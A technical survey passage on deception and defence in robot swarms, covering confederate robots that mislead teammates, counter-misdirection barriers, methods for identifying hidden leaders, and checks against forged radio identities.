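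To turn confederates away, the swarm must be able to check which robots belong. Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin (2008), in *Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics*, pointed out that such checks depend on identity, and that individual identities may be undesirable in a swarm. One compromise would be a secret key shared by all the robots, which would prove that a robot belonged without revealing which one it was. This would keep out the 2017 confederates until the enemy captured a robot and copied its key. Higgins and colleagues also warned that an attacker could tamper with a captured robot and return it to the swarm.

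They also pointed out that if a detector learns what is normal from the swarm, an intruder could gradually change the swarm's typical behaviour until its own no longer looked strange. Wenger and colleagues avoided this by training on simulations of honest robots. In their 2026 paper, they suggest adapting the detector to new settings with limited new data, which could bring the risk back if confederates were present during data collection.

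Detection requires the swarm to give up some anonymity. Teammates can judge a robot's moves only if they can link each position it broadcasts to the one before, and to exclude it they have to know which messages to ignore. Excluding it would achieve little if it could return under a new name.

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, tried to let new robots join a swarm while protecting it from dishonest ones. The robots estimated how much of a floor was white. Twelve robots did this poorly in a large arena, but the error fell towards zero as honest robots joined, up to a total of 30. The robots voted on which members to remove, and a new robot couldn't vote until it had supplied enough valid estimates. When the swarm required ten valid estimates instead of one, it expelled fewer honest robots and caught at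 least as many faulty or malicious ones.

A confederate can pass this kind of probation by behaving well until it gets a vote. Some malicious robots in the study also kept their false reports close to the swarm's average, and in one experiment such robots still made up about a third of the swarm.

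## Blocking a misled group: the 2021 counter-misdirection experiment

A team can also defend itself without identifying the confederates. Pettinati and colleagues mentioned in their 2020 paper that they were already testing "counteragents" against their own deceivers. Chen and Arkin presented the result in 2021 at an IEEE conference on intelligence and safety in robotics. Their counter-misdirection agent, or CMA, predicts where a fast-moving group is going, gets in front of it and drives the marks back. It leaves the leader and the confederates free to continue to the goal without the marks.

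The deceivers were the leader and two confederates from the 2020 simulations, running the same programs on the same field. They had no information about the CMAs and did nothing to avoid them.

### What a CMA has to go on

According to Arkin's project slides, a CMA can't tell the leader and confederates from the marks and doesn't know where the goal is. It therefore treats every robot that isn't a CMA as a mark and relies entirely on movement.

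At first, a CMA wanders near the start like the other robots. It counts the robots moving with intent, as a mark does, but when the count passes its own threshold, it stops and watches for a set time instead of following. It calculates the velocity of each fast robot in view by dividing the distance between the robot's first and latest positions by the time between them. It uses these velocities to estimate the group's velocity, and takes the centre of the latest positions as the group's location.

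The CMA then assumes that the group will keep going in a straight line. Chen and Arkin argue that this is reasonable because the leader heads almost directly for the goal and the others follow it or one another.

### Where to meet the group

To find the meeting point, put the CMA at the origin of a map. The centre of the group is at (a, b) and moves by (f_x, f_y) in each unit of time. The CMA drives at speed v. After m time units, the group will be at (a + m·f_x, b + m·f_y), and the CMA can have driven a distance of m·v. They can meet when the group's distance from the origin equals m·v:

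(a + m·f_x)² + (b + m·f_y)² = m²v²

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the powers of m gives

(f_x² + f_y² − v²)m² + 2(af_x + bf_y)m + (a² + b²) = 0.

If the CMA is faster than the group, this equation has exactly one positive solution, so the CMA can always catch up. A slower CMA can reach the group only if the group is moving towards it at a suitable angle.

Suppose the group is 40 metres west and 30 metres north of the CMA, at (−40, 30), and moves due east at 1 metre per second. The CMA drives at 1.5 metres per second. The equation becomes

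−1.25m² − 80m + 2500 = 0,

and its positive solution is about 23 seconds. By then the group has reached (−17, 30). That point is 34.5 metres from where the CMA started, which is a 23-second drive at 1.5 metres per second.

The algorithm that Chen and Arkin printed appears to contain a slip. It gives the middle coefficient as af_x + bf_y, without the 2, but then uses the standard quadratic formula, which requires the 2. In this example, the slip would do no harm, because the CMA would go to (−8.5, 30) and arrive about ten seconds before the group.

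The slip would matter when a CMA has to chase a group from behind. Suppose the group is 20 metres ahead and moving directly away, with the speeds unchanged. The correct equation gives a meeting point 60 metres from the CMA's starting position, reached after 40 seconds. The printed version gives 47.6 metres, and the CMA would get there four seconds after the group had passed. Chasing is probably the usual case, since the CMAs start in the same area as the marks and stand still while they observe.

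The CMAs' results suggest that the program used the correct equation or had enough margin to absorb the error. The factor β, which scales the speed used in the calculation, could provide that margin. If a CMA plans for a lower speed than it can reach, it chooses a point further ahead and arrives early.

### A barrier that stops only the marks

When a CMA reaches its meeting point, it stops and turns black. The program for a mark that is following others includes an arrow pointing away from any black robot within 16 metres. At a distance of d metres, the arrow's strength is (16 − d)/16, multiplied by a "fear" weight. The leader and confederates have no such arrow, so they drive straight through the barrier, which Chen and Arkin compare to a sieve.

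The push always points away from the CMA, so a CMA that arrived late and turned black behind the marks would drive them on towards the goal, as the pusher did in 2019.

CMAs watching the same group would otherwise choose nearly the same meeting point, and their fields would mostly overlap. Each CMA therefore shifts its point at right angles to the group's path. CMAs that have already turned black also push the others further to the side. The CMAs form a line across the path without exchanging messages.

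The fear weight must be high enough to overcome the pull of the robots beyond the barrier. A mark can follow fast robots up to 30 metres away. Suppose the leader and both confederates have passed the CMA and are 20 metres ahead of a mark, and that the pull starts at a distance of 5 metres. By the 2020 formula, each of the three robots pulls with a strength of (20 − 5)/(30 − 5) = 0.6, for a total of 1.8. If the mark is 8 metres in front of the CMA, the push is half the fear weight. If the pull has a weight of 1, the fear weight must be at least 3.6 to stop the mark there.

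But the barrier doesn't have to hold for long. The marks that reached the goal covered roughly 200 metres in 200 seconds, so the group moved at about 1 metre per second. Ten seconds later, the three deceivers in the example would be 30 metres ahead, and soon after that they would stop pulling altogether. The mark would then go back to milling about unless it could still see enough other fast robots. This follows from the robots' rules, but Chen and Arkin did not measure how long the marks stayed at the barrier.

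### What happened in the trials

Chen and Arkin ran 50 trials of each condition, with a limit of 360 steps. The table gives the misdirection rate, which is the average percentage of marks that reached the goal area, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Marks | No CMAs | 1 CMA | 3 CMAs | 5 CMAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 (0) | 52.0 (48.9) | 13.9 (34.2) | 2.0 (12.1) |
| 8 | 100 (0) | 58.6 (48.9) | 22.0 (47.5) | 4.7 (20.9) |

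A single CMA's 52 per cent average must come from stopping the whole group in about half the trials and almost nobody in the rest, not from usually saving two marks out of four. Results between 0 and 100 that average 52 can have a standard deviation close to 50, which is about the maximum, only when nearly every result is 0 or 100.

The same arithmetic shows an error in the table's entry for eight marks and three CMAs. Percentages that average 22 over 50 trials can't have a standard deviation above about 42, so either the mean of 22.0 or the standard deviation of 47.5 must be wrong.

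The benefit of adding CMAs is far too large to be due to chance. The effect of group size is less certain. More marks got through in the larger group for each number of CMAs tested, but with one CMA and 50 trials, each rate is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

Chen and Arkin give two reasons why CMAs failed. A CMA sometimes predicted the wrong path, so the group met only the edge of its field or missed the field completely. The marks could also see almost twice as far as the field reached, so a mark that drifted round the edge could still follow the robots on the other side. Several CMAs formed a wider barrier, which could still work if one was out of place.

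The travel times support this explanation. Marks that reached the goal took an average of 199 to 201 seconds in every condition, with or without CMAs. If they had pushed through the barrier or made a long detour, they should have arrived later. They seem to have passed the barrier with hardly any delay.

The barrier also worked less well when the robots kept further apart, because this made the group wider. Chen and Arkin increased the distance at which robots began to avoid each other from 3 metres to 6. The misdirection rate for four marks rose from 52 to 69 per cent with one CMA, from 13.9 to 18.1 per cent with three, and from 2 to 4.5 per cent with five. They conclude that the defence works as long as the barrier is wider than the group.

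A mark that stopped 15 metres short of the goal area counted as a success for the defence, and the CMAs did nothing to bring it back. A low misdirection rate therefore doesn't mean that the marks were back where they belonged. Stopping the marks elsewhere would be enough to defeat a deceiver that wanted them at one particular place, but a deceiver that only wanted to draw guards away from a gate might succeed even with a misdirection rate of zero.

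The marks in these trials were also very easy to mislead, since all of them reached the goal when there were no CMAs. A group with higher thresholds might be easier to defend. If the barrier stopped a few of its members, the others would count fewer fast robots and might drop out as well.

### A leader that takes an erratic path

The CMAs' main weakness was their assumption that the group would move in a straight line. Chen and Arkin increased the weight on the leader's random movement, so it changed direction more often on its way to the goal. The table gives the percentage of marks that reached the goal:

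| Weight of random movement | No CMAs | 1 CMA | 3 CMAs | 5 CMAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 52.0 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 71.8 | 33.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 80.8 | 47.3 | 25.0 |

Doubling the weight made three CMAs only about as effective as one had been before. It also didn't reduce the deceiver's performance by this measure, because a leader with no CMAs in its way still delivered every mark.

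A small error in the predicted direction can put a CMA well out of position. If its meeting point is 60 metres ahead of the group and its estimate of the direction is wrong by 10°, it will be about 11 metres to one side of the group's path. With an error of 20°, it will be about 22 metres away, beyond the 16-metre reach of its field.

A leader that knew about the CMAs could do better than wander at random. Each CMA makes one prediction and then drives to the place it has chosen, so the leader could run straight while the CMAs were watching and turn once they had set off. No one has tested this, but by the same geometry, a 30° turn made 60 metres before the barrier would take the group about 35 metres to one side of it.

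An experiment with fish suggests that a better pursuer could cope with some of this. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, repeatedly tested fish against robotic prey. Some always escaped in the same direction, and others in random directions. Unpredictable escape gave the prey no clear benefit, because the fish changed how they hunted. A CMA can't adjust like this, but a later version could keep watching as it drove and update its meeting point. It would still have to be fast enough to follow each change of course.

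Newer defences do keep adjusting. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning*, programmed defenders to form an open arc in front of a group of attackers, close it into a ring and escort the attackers to a safe area. As the attackers move, a program trained by trial and error in simulation updates five numbers that describe the formation's position, direction, spacing and opening. Its training covered many attacking strategies, so nobody has to specify in advance which one it will face. The attackers could outmanoeuvre the defenders, so the defenders had to compensate with the shape of their formation. The researchers also ran the method on real robots, with seven defenders and three attackers.

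Those defenders have a big advantage over CMAs because they know which place the attackers want to reach. *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in Three-dimensional Spaces* (Zhang, Chipade and Panagou, 2020) identifies where attackers must start for defenders at given positions to be certain of getting ahead of them on the shortest route to the protected area. A CMA has no such guarantee, because it must infer the destination from the movement of a group that may be trying to mislead it. If there are only a few places worth luring a team to, the team could give its CMAs a list of them, which would make a wandering leader less of a problem.

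### Three runs in the Robotarium

Chen and Arkin also tried the defence on real robots in the Robotarium. They ran three trials, with zero, one and three CMAs. Each trial had four marks, two confederates and a leader. They report that the robots behaved much as the simulated ones had, and that three CMAs kept the marks out of the goal area. As in the earlier studies, these runs were only demonstrations.

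The small arena makes the runs harder to interpret. *Robotarium*, a Georgia Tech news article about the laboratory, gives the arena's size as 12 by 14 feet. If the 240-metre field were scaled down to the arena's longer side, a CMA's 16-metre range would become less than 30 centimetres. The palm-sized robots would also take up much more of the field than they did in simulation. Chen and Arkin adjusted the settings to suit the smaller space.

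The laboratory's safety system may also have helped to block the marks. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes rules that alter a user's commands just enough to prevent collisions. According to *GTernal*, a paper by Kim, Davis and colleagues on the laboratory's robots, such rules can leave robots in deadlock, where they avoid each other but make no progress. A mark facing a row of three stationary CMAs might therefore stop even if it did not avoid black robots. A fourth run with three CMAs that never turned black would show how much of the blocking came from the colour.

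### Anyone can turn black

The defending team programmed the marks to flee from anything black, no matter which robot gives the signal. A deceiver could exploit this by building a confederate that can change colour. It could travel at the back of the group and turn black whenever the marks slowed down, driving them towards the leader. This would recreate the push and pull that worked so well in 2019.

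The same trick might open a gap in the barrier. A CMA heading to its meeting point moves sideways away from any nearby black robot, so that the CMAs spread out. If a confederate reached the middle of the path first and turned black, the approaching CMAs would move away from it on both sides. The marks would avoid it too, so it would have to change back before they arrived. Chen and Arkin's deceivers never tried to copy the signal, and both attacks are inferences from the published rules.

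A deceiver might be able to exploit those rules without reading them. Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, simulated ten "sheep" robots that responded to colours. Depending on their program, the sheep approached robots showing magenta, fled from robots showing cyan, or did both. Two automatic design methods produced programs for five shepherd robots, which had to gather the sheep, scatter them or drive them to marked areas. The methods had no access to the sheep's program, but they could run 100,000 simulations of how the sheep reacted. Overall, the resulting shepherds outperformed those that human experts designed under the same conditions. A deceiver would need a similar chance to experiment, perhaps with a captured robot or a good simulation of one.

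One remedy is for CMAs to prove their identity using existing methods for authenticating robots. Another is to do without a special signal. In *Redirecting counter-moving swarms through collision*, Hindes, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when two swarms meet and their members attract one another. In one simulation, 10 robots that preferred to move left at 0.16 metres per second ran into 20 that preferred to move right at 0.05 metres per second. The swarms merged and moved left. When all the robots affect each other equally, the merged swarm moves at the average of their preferred velocities, which here is 0.02 metres per second to the left.

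CMAs could similarly drive quickly back towards the start instead of stopping in front of the group, because marks follow fast robots in any direction. A deceiver would gain little by copying this signal, because it already attracts marks by moving fast. But the CMAs would raise the count of every mark that saw them, and might set off marks that had so far stayed put. No one has tried this with threshold-following marks.

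### Blocking a move the team wanted to make

A CMA treats several robots moving fast in roughly the same direction as evidence of misdirection. A team setting off for a new work site moves in the same way, so the CMAs would block the kind of move that the following rule is meant to allow.

Chen and Arkin did not measure false alarms, because every trial included a deceiving team, but their results suggest that false alarms would be common. The leader and confederates didn't react to the CMAs, and an honest leader with two quick followers could move in exactly the same way. Five CMAs should therefore stop an honest group of four marks about as often as they stopped a misled one, letting only about 2 per cent of its members through. If 5 of a team's 100 group moves were misdirections, the CMAs would prevent nearly all the harm from those 5 but also block nearly all of the other 95.

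Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh did test for false alarms in a different kind of defence. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), four simulated defenders guarded an area against intruders, and large language models chose their tasks. In some runs, the researchers added a bird and two civilian drones and gave the models a picture of each object. Any defender that collided with one of these harmless objects was lost. Teams using a cheaper model lost 3 to 5 of their 20 defenders over five runs, nearly all to civilian drones, while teams using a more capable model lost none.

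Ullah and colleagues then replaced the pictures of the intruders with pictures of drones built from stuffed birds. The more capable model did not pursue intruders in about 60 per cent of its decisions, compared with 1 to 16 per cent before. When they added one sentence warning that intruders might be disguised as birds, this fell to between 0 and 25 per cent. These figures come from only five runs per team, but they show that an opponent can imitate whatever sign of harmlessness a defence is taught to accept. If CMAs let a group pass whenever its leader showed a certain colour, the deceiver's leader would show that colour too.

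A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but the CMAs would start moving later. If a group moves at 1 metre per second and a CMA behind it can drive at 1.5, each second of delay lets the group travel 3 metres further before the CMA catches up. A 30-second delay would add 90 metres, and the CMA would need still more time to get in front. A higher threshold also wouldn't help when a large part of the team had a good reason to move together.

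Honeybees face a similar choice when something disturbs the hive, since a bee that stings a passing animal may die needlessly. *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation* describes a model of how bees might learn when to sting, in which some trials contain no predator. As these false alarms became more common, the simulated bees became less likely to sting at first, but as other bees released alarm pheromone, their probability of stinging still rose to a similar maximum. CMAs could also respond in stages, with one taking a closer look before the others joined it. To find out whether this helped, researchers would first have to run trials with an honest leader.

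## Finding the hidden leader of a moving group

A line of CMAs can stop the marks, but the deceiver's leader keeps going and can come back for them later. To prevent a second attempt, the team has to work out which robot is leading. If all the robots look alike, an observer can identify the leader only from how the robots move.

### Which robot turns first

A leader often gives itself away by turning before the others. Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, fitted homing pigeons with GPS loggers that recorded their positions five times a second, and released them in flocks of up to ten. For each pair of birds, they calculated how well one bird's direction matched the other's a short time τ later:

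C_ij(τ) = average over time of v_i(t) · v_j(t + τ)

Here v_i(t) is an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction bird i is flying at time t. The product is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers tried a range of delays and kept the one that gave the highest C. If bird j's headings best match bird i's headings from 0.4 seconds earlier, bird i is leading.

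In about 63 per cent of pairs, one bird clearly led the other, and the average delay was 0.37 seconds. In 12 of the 15 flights, the pairs fitted into a ranking, with no loop in which A led B, B led C and C led A. *Entropy-production cost limits hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026) uses the same kind of delay to rank birds in flocks of two, four and eight.

The delay can be misleading, though, because being in front may be enough to produce it. Nagy and colleagues found that the leading birds tended to fly near the front. *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions in flocking* describes simulations in which particles moved one behind the other along a common path, and the one in front appeared to turn first. When the path bends, the front particle turns into the bend at once, while the one behind briefly swings towards the outside. For the same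 reason, a mark that happened to be at the front of a misled group could look like its leader.

A more general measure, transfer entropy, captures how much one robot's present heading helps to predict another's next heading, beyond what the second robot's own present heading predicts. It can detect relationships that a simple correlation misses. But Sattari, Basak and colleagues (2020), in *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion*, showed that it can misrepresent influence even with only two particles. Suppose robot B reverses direction whenever robot A's light is on. We can't predict B's next heading from the light alone, because we also need B's present heading. Yet transfer entropy counts all of that information as flowing from A to B.

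### Training a flock to hide its leader

Early work on robot leaders treated the observer as an enemy who could disable the whole team by finding and destroying the one robot that knows the route. In *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams*, Zheng, Panerati and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to make the leader hard to find, which they called private flocking.

Nine simulated quadcopters followed Reynolds's flocking rules. One of them, the leader, also followed a route that only it had, and the others had no information about which robot was the leader. An observer, a neural network, received every robot's position over five seconds and predicted which one was the leader. It was right 86.9 per cent of the time on flocks with settings chosen by hand, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing.

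The researchers then set the flock and the observer against each other. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best settings and makes new ones by mixing and altering them, adjusted 15 numbers that controlled the flock. These included how strongly the robots lined up with one another and where the leader started. Settings scored well if the robots flew smoothly together and the observer made mistakes. After each of 50 rounds, the researchers retrained the observer on the latest flights.

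The flocks got better at hiding their leaders without losing formation, although they improved more slowly at hiding than at flying. On a straight route, the nine robots' speeds had indistinguishable distributions, so a rule such as "the leader is the fastest" would have failed. The private flocks tended to fly slightly slower and less smoothly. Leaders were harder to hide on straight and zigzag routes than on curving ones.

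The leader was only partly hidden. In another test on new flights with the improved settings, an observer that had trained against the curving flocks still identified the leader on straight and zigzag routes much more often than chance.

Deka, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the 15 numbers with neural networks that learned by trial and error. They trained six simulated robots in three stages. First, the robots learned to reach a goal that only the leader knew. Next, an observer learned to identify the leader from their paths. Finally, a new set of robots learned to reach the goal, but lost points at every step where the observer correctly identified the leader.

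Before the third stage, the observer identified the leader correctly 99 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for random guessing. In one example it found the leader within ten steps. After the third stage, the leader escaped detection in most cases, though the team reached the goal slightly less efficiently. The leader now moved within the group instead of driving ahead, and at times a follower seemed to be leading.

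Deka and colleagues also paid about 30 people per method to watch 50 videos each and pick out the leader. People were less accurate and less confident with the new method than with any of the others. Zheng and colleagues' method was worse at hiding the leader from people than simply training the robots to reach the goal. So a flock that hides its leader from one observer may not hide it from others. The artificial observer in Deka and colleagues' study also stopped learning before the robots began to hide from it, so a new one trained on the later paths might do better.

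Neither method would transfer easily to a deceiver, who controls only the leader and the confederates. In both studies the researchers adjusted the followers as well as the leader, so the whole team helped to hide the leader. In Deka and colleagues' design, each follower's program has a separate input for the leader's position and speed, so the followers can respond to small movements that an outsider would miss. The marks run their own side's program, and they might not follow a leader whose cues are too subtle.

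### A robot that pushes its way in

Both observers only watched, but Bachoumas and Artemiadis argue in *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies* (December 2025) that an attacker would learn more by provoking the swarm. Their prober is a robot that drives in among the others, pushes them out of position and has to work out which one is leading.

In their simulation, the swarm flocks towards a goal that only the leader knows. The leader tries to stay near the middle of its followers as well as reach the goal, so it isn't always in front. Any robot within a set distance of the prober moves away from it, and moves faster the closer the prober gets. The leader reacts in the same way as the other robots. The prober sees where the robots are relative to itself and how the swarm as a whole is moving, including its speed, direction and rotation. It also counts how often it has been close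 to each robot.

Bachoumas and Artemiadis trained the prober by trial and error, with a reward for spending its contacts on the leader. At each step, the program works out a score Q for the leader, which is the average of two numbers. One is the leader's share of all contacts so far. The other is a sharper version of that share, which rises quickly towards 1 once the leader has a few more contacts than any other robot. In a swarm of N robots, the main reward is

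N·Q − 1.

Suppose there are 15 robots, and the prober has had ten contacts with the leader and five with each of two followers. The leader's plain share is 0.5 and its sharpened share is about 0.99, so Q is about 0.74 and the reward is about 10 out of a possible 14. If the prober then drifts away from the leader, the program cuts this reward to a quarter. It also subtracts small amounts for being far from the leader and for jerky driving.

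The program that assigns these rewards requires the leader's identity, but the prober never receives that information, so it can earn high rewards only by learning what sets leaders apart. The system bases its final identification on the prober's behavior. Every robot starts with the same probability of being the leader, and a statistical model raises or lowers each probability according to how the prober has divided its contacts. In effect, the system selects the robot that the prober has chosen to stay near.

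### How often the prober was right

Bachoumas and Artemiadis trained the prober on swarms of 15 robots with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second. They then tested it on 1,000 simulated swarms of 19 robots at the same speed, and it identified the leader correctly in 75.8 per cent of them. Guessing would be right in about 5 per cent. When the swarm's top speed rose to 0.5 metres per second, faster than the prober could usually drive, it was still right in 70.7 per cent of 1,000 trials. Its wrong answers often came with low confidence, so a user could ignore low-confidence answers and wait for more contacts.

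Without further training, the prober also earned high rewards across much of the range tested, which covered swarms of 6 to 19 robots and top speeds from 0.23 to 0.5 metres per second. A high reward means the prober spent its time with the leader, which should help it identify the leader correctly, but the reward doesn't measure accuracy. The only accuracy rates are the two for 19 robots.

The researchers also used rewards to compare their design with others. They tried three simpler versions of the part of the prober's network that processes positions and contacts, and all three earned less than the original. The worst had the same main components as the original but added their outputs instead of multiplying them, and the larger numbers from one component drowned out those from the other.

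All of these designs controlled a robot that pushed its way into the swarm. None only watched, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pushing helped. Deka and colleagues' observer scored 99 per cent, but that isn't a fair comparison because it watched six robots that weren't trying to hide their leader. Settling the question would require testing a passive observer and a probing robot on the same swarms.

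The hardware trials used eight small wheeled robots in an arena of 16 by 14 feet. Seven formed the swarm and one was the prober, which ran the program it had learned in simulation. It chose a new movement 5 times a second, compared with 20 in the simulation. In one run, it reached a follower after 25 seconds, moved into the middle of the swarm and had identified the leader by 100 seconds. In another, the researchers cut off its view of two followers after 131 seconds. Its confidence in the correct robot fell from 93 to about 41 per cent, then recovered as it made new contacts. These runs show that the prober can work on real robots whose wheels slip, but Bachoumas and Artemiadis give no success rate for the hardware trials.

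### The same tool in defence

In this study, as in the two earlier ones, the observer is the attacker. Bachoumas and Artemiadis suggest building good probers so that engineers can train swarms to withstand them. A team that suspected infiltration could also send a prober among its own robots to look for one that was misleading the others.

A defender would have some advantages over an attacker. It knows its own robots' program, so it can predict how an honest robot should react to a push, and it can train the prober on a simulation of its own team. But a deceiver with a similar prober could train its leader to evade it, as Deka and colleagues trained theirs.

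The larger problem is that the leader in the 2025 simulation is unusually powerful. Each follower steers towards a point that depends on its neighbours' positions and the leader's. If it has n neighbours and the leader has weight w, that point is

(sum of the neighbours' positions + w × the leader's position) / (n + w).

The leader's position affects followers at any distance. Suppose a follower has four ordinary neighbours and w is 4. If the prober pushes the leader a metre to one side, the point moves half a metre, and the points for all the other followers shift in a similar way at the same time. If it pushes one of the four neighbours a metre instead, the point moves 12.5 centimetres, and only the robots near that neighbour are affected.

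A confederate with only an ordinary member's influence would produce no such contrast. In a swarm without a powerful leader, a robot with four neighbours steers towards their average position. Pushing one neighbour by a metre moves that average by 25 centimetres, whether the neighbour is a confederate or an honest robot. Bachoumas and Artemiadis report that information about the whole swarm's motion was crucial to the prober's success. This suggests that the prober relies on large, swarm-wide reactions, which such a confederate wouldn't cause. Nobody has tested the prober on this kind of confederate, but it would probably be less accurate.

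Results from passive methods support the same conclusion. Basak, Sattari and colleagues (2020), in *An information-theoretic approach to infer the underlying interaction domain among elements*, used transfer entropy to distinguish leaders from followers in an alignment model where a leader's heading counted 1.05 times as much as a follower's. The method worked better when the gap between the two weights was larger and when recordings were longer. A deceiver that needs to lead a team away only once may not provide a long recording.

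### Leaders with ordinary influence

Experiments with real robots show how weak such a leader's influence can be. *Anonymous leadership and stochastic resonance in collectives of self-propelled robots* (Dizenhaus, De Simone and Patterson, 2025) describes a test with one leader among 19 Kilobots, robots about 3 centimetres wide that move by vibrating. Each follower turned either clockwise or anticlockwise. Every second, it read messages from two randomly chosen neighbours and switched direction if both were turning the other way. Otherwise it switched with a small probability p. The leader ignored its neighbours and reversed at fixed intervals, and its messages counted no more than any other robot's.

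The group visibly tended to follow the leader only when p was 8 or 14 per cent. At 2 per cent, the group kept turning the same way and the leader had almost no effect. At 20 per cent, random switching hid whatever effect the leader had. An observer looking for a robot whose movements predict the group's would therefore succeed only under some conditions. But at 2 per cent the leader should be easy to spot anyway, because it keeps reversing while the others don't.

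An observer may find a confederate more easily by measuring how much its neighbours influence it than by measuring its influence on them. Sun, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Information Transfer in Swarms with Leaders*, simulated a swarm in which 15 per cent of the members were covert leaders. These members preferred to travel to the right, and the others treated them as ordinary neighbours. The researchers couldn't pick out the leaders by eye, but as the swarm organised itself, the leaders received markedly less information from their neighbours than the followers did, as measured by a form of transfer entropy. This makes sense, because a robot that steers partly by a private preference depends less on the robots around it. Sun and colleagues knew which members were leaders and compared the averages of the two groups, so they did not show that an observer could use the difference to identify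 an individual leader.

Matmon and Zelazo (2025), in *Fiedler-Based Characterization and Identification of Leaders in Semi-Autonomous Networks*, identified particular robots as leaders. In their model, each robot moves towards the robots it is linked to, and all links count equally. A leader is also drawn towards its own fixed point, which acts like one extra neighbour that never moves and slows the leader as the group settles. In a large group with many links among the followers, a leader with d links moves at roughly d/(d + 1) of the followers' speed. That is 80 per cent with four links and 95 per cent with 19, so a well-connected leader is harder to spot.

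The observer only has to list the speeds in order and look for the largest gap, without a map of the links. In an example with ten robots, the three leaders had relative speeds of about 0.26 to 0.27 and the followers 0.32 to 0.35, so the method found all three leaders. But the proof requires leaders that aren't linked to each other, while a confederate in the 2020 simulations stays close to its leader. The method also works only once the group is settling, and by then a misled team might be almost where the deceiver wants it.

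A prober could look for the same lack of response much sooner by pushing a suspect's neighbours instead of the suspect. Suppose a robot in an alignment model has four neighbours, all facing north like itself, and the prober turns the four neighbours 30° to the east. An honest robot would turn about 24° at the next step, while a confederate that always holds its heading wouldn't turn. This test follows from the model's rules, but nobody has tried it. It would miss Wang and Han's rule-following confederates, which would turn as an honest robot does.

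### Leading is not proof of deception

All of these methods assume that the group has at least one leader. The learned observers and the prober assume exactly one, so they always pick out a robot. A team worried about infiltration doesn't know whether it has a confederate. If it ran the prober as a routine check and every robot was honest, the prober would still pick one, though perhaps with low confidence.

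A detector like Wenger and colleagues' can show a team which robot to investigate by finding the one that is steering, but it wouldn't show whether that robot is deceptive. Leading is normal in a team that relies on leaders, and an honest robot that leads others to useful work also turns first, holds its course and pays less attention to its neighbours. The detector might even flag such a robot with high confidence. To decide whether to keep following the robot, the team also needs to know where it is going and whether there is any good reason to go there.

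## Deciding which teammates to trust

A robot that copies headings or counts fast robots gives every neighbour the same weight, so a confederate influences it as much as any other neighbour does. A team can change this by including a judgement about trust in the rule. Each robot might ignore neighbours whose messages look forged, or discard the most extreme headings around it, no matter who shows them. Unlike Chen and Arkin's blocking robots, this defence needs no extra machines, and it can start working before the group has moved.

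### One robot with many names

In a team that communicates by radio, the easiest way for one robot to gain influence is to pose as several. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The attacker sends messages under many identities, each with an invented position, and its teammates treat every identity as a separate robot.

The marks in the 2020 simulations relied on sight, so a leader could not have added invented robots to their count. If they had received each other's positions by radio instead, a leader could have invented six fast-moving companions. Together with the leader itself, these would have met even the highest threshold in the hard-to-persuade group, which was 7, without any confederates.

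*Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2002 proof by Douceur that practical distributed networks can't rule out Sybil attacks without a central authority. Such an authority could give each robot a secret key, but the keys are hard to manage when robots keep joining and leaving.

### Checking where a message comes from

Gil and colleagues check the radio signal instead of the message. A signal travels straight to the receiver and also bounces off walls and objects, so it arrives from several directions at different strengths, a pattern they call a spatial fingerprint. An attacker can write anything in a message, but it can't choose how the signal bounces. Measuring the directions normally takes a bulky array of antennas, but a small robot can do it with an ordinary Wi-Fi card by spinning on the spot while it takes readings.

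The receiving robot then gives each sender i a weight between 0 and 1:

weight of i = honesty of i × (1 − similarity of i to j), multiplied over every other sender j

A sender's honesty is high if its signal arrives from the direction of its reported position. Two senders' similarity is high if their fingerprints match. A sender with an honesty of 0.9 has a weight of 0.81 if its closest match has a similarity of 0.1 and the rest have none. If it instead shares a radio with another identity and their similarity is 0.95, its weight falls to 0.045.

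*Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, an earlier version of the work by Kumar, Gil and colleagues, gives the test results. A small drone listened to ground robots, one of which sent messages under two to nine forged identities. The drone flagged any sender with a weight below 0.5. The researchers compared this with a simpler method that uses only signal strength. The table shows the results as percentages.

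| Attacker | Fingerprints: forgeries caught | Fingerprints: false alarms | Signal strength: forgeries caught | Signal strength: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 96.3 | 3.0 | 81.5 | 9.1 |
| Moving | 96.3 | 6.1 | 85.2 | 6.1 |
| Changing its transmission power | 100 | 3.0 | 74.1 | 27.3 |

In a chamber that absorbed reflections, the fingerprint method mistook an honest robot for a forged one when the robot and the attacker were less than about 3° apart. In an ordinary room, reflections made it possible to distinguish the two even when they were exactly in line.

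The honesty check might also catch Wenger and colleagues' spoofing confederate, which broadcast the positions of a normal robot while it drove somewhere else. Its signal would have come from a direction that didn't match those positions.

### Pooling opinions

A single radio reading is often wrong, and collecting enough readings takes time. *Crowd Vetting* (Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil, 2020) shortens the wait by letting robots consult each other.

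In the model, every message comes with a score between 0 (probably forged) and 1 (probably genuine). Scores for a genuine sender average at least ½ + ε, and scores for a forged one average at most ½ − ε. ε measures the quality of the evidence, and if it were zero, the scores would not reliably distinguish genuine senders from forged ones.

A robot working alone can add up a sender's scores over r messages and trust the sender if the total is at least r/2. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most

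log(1/δ) / (2ε²)

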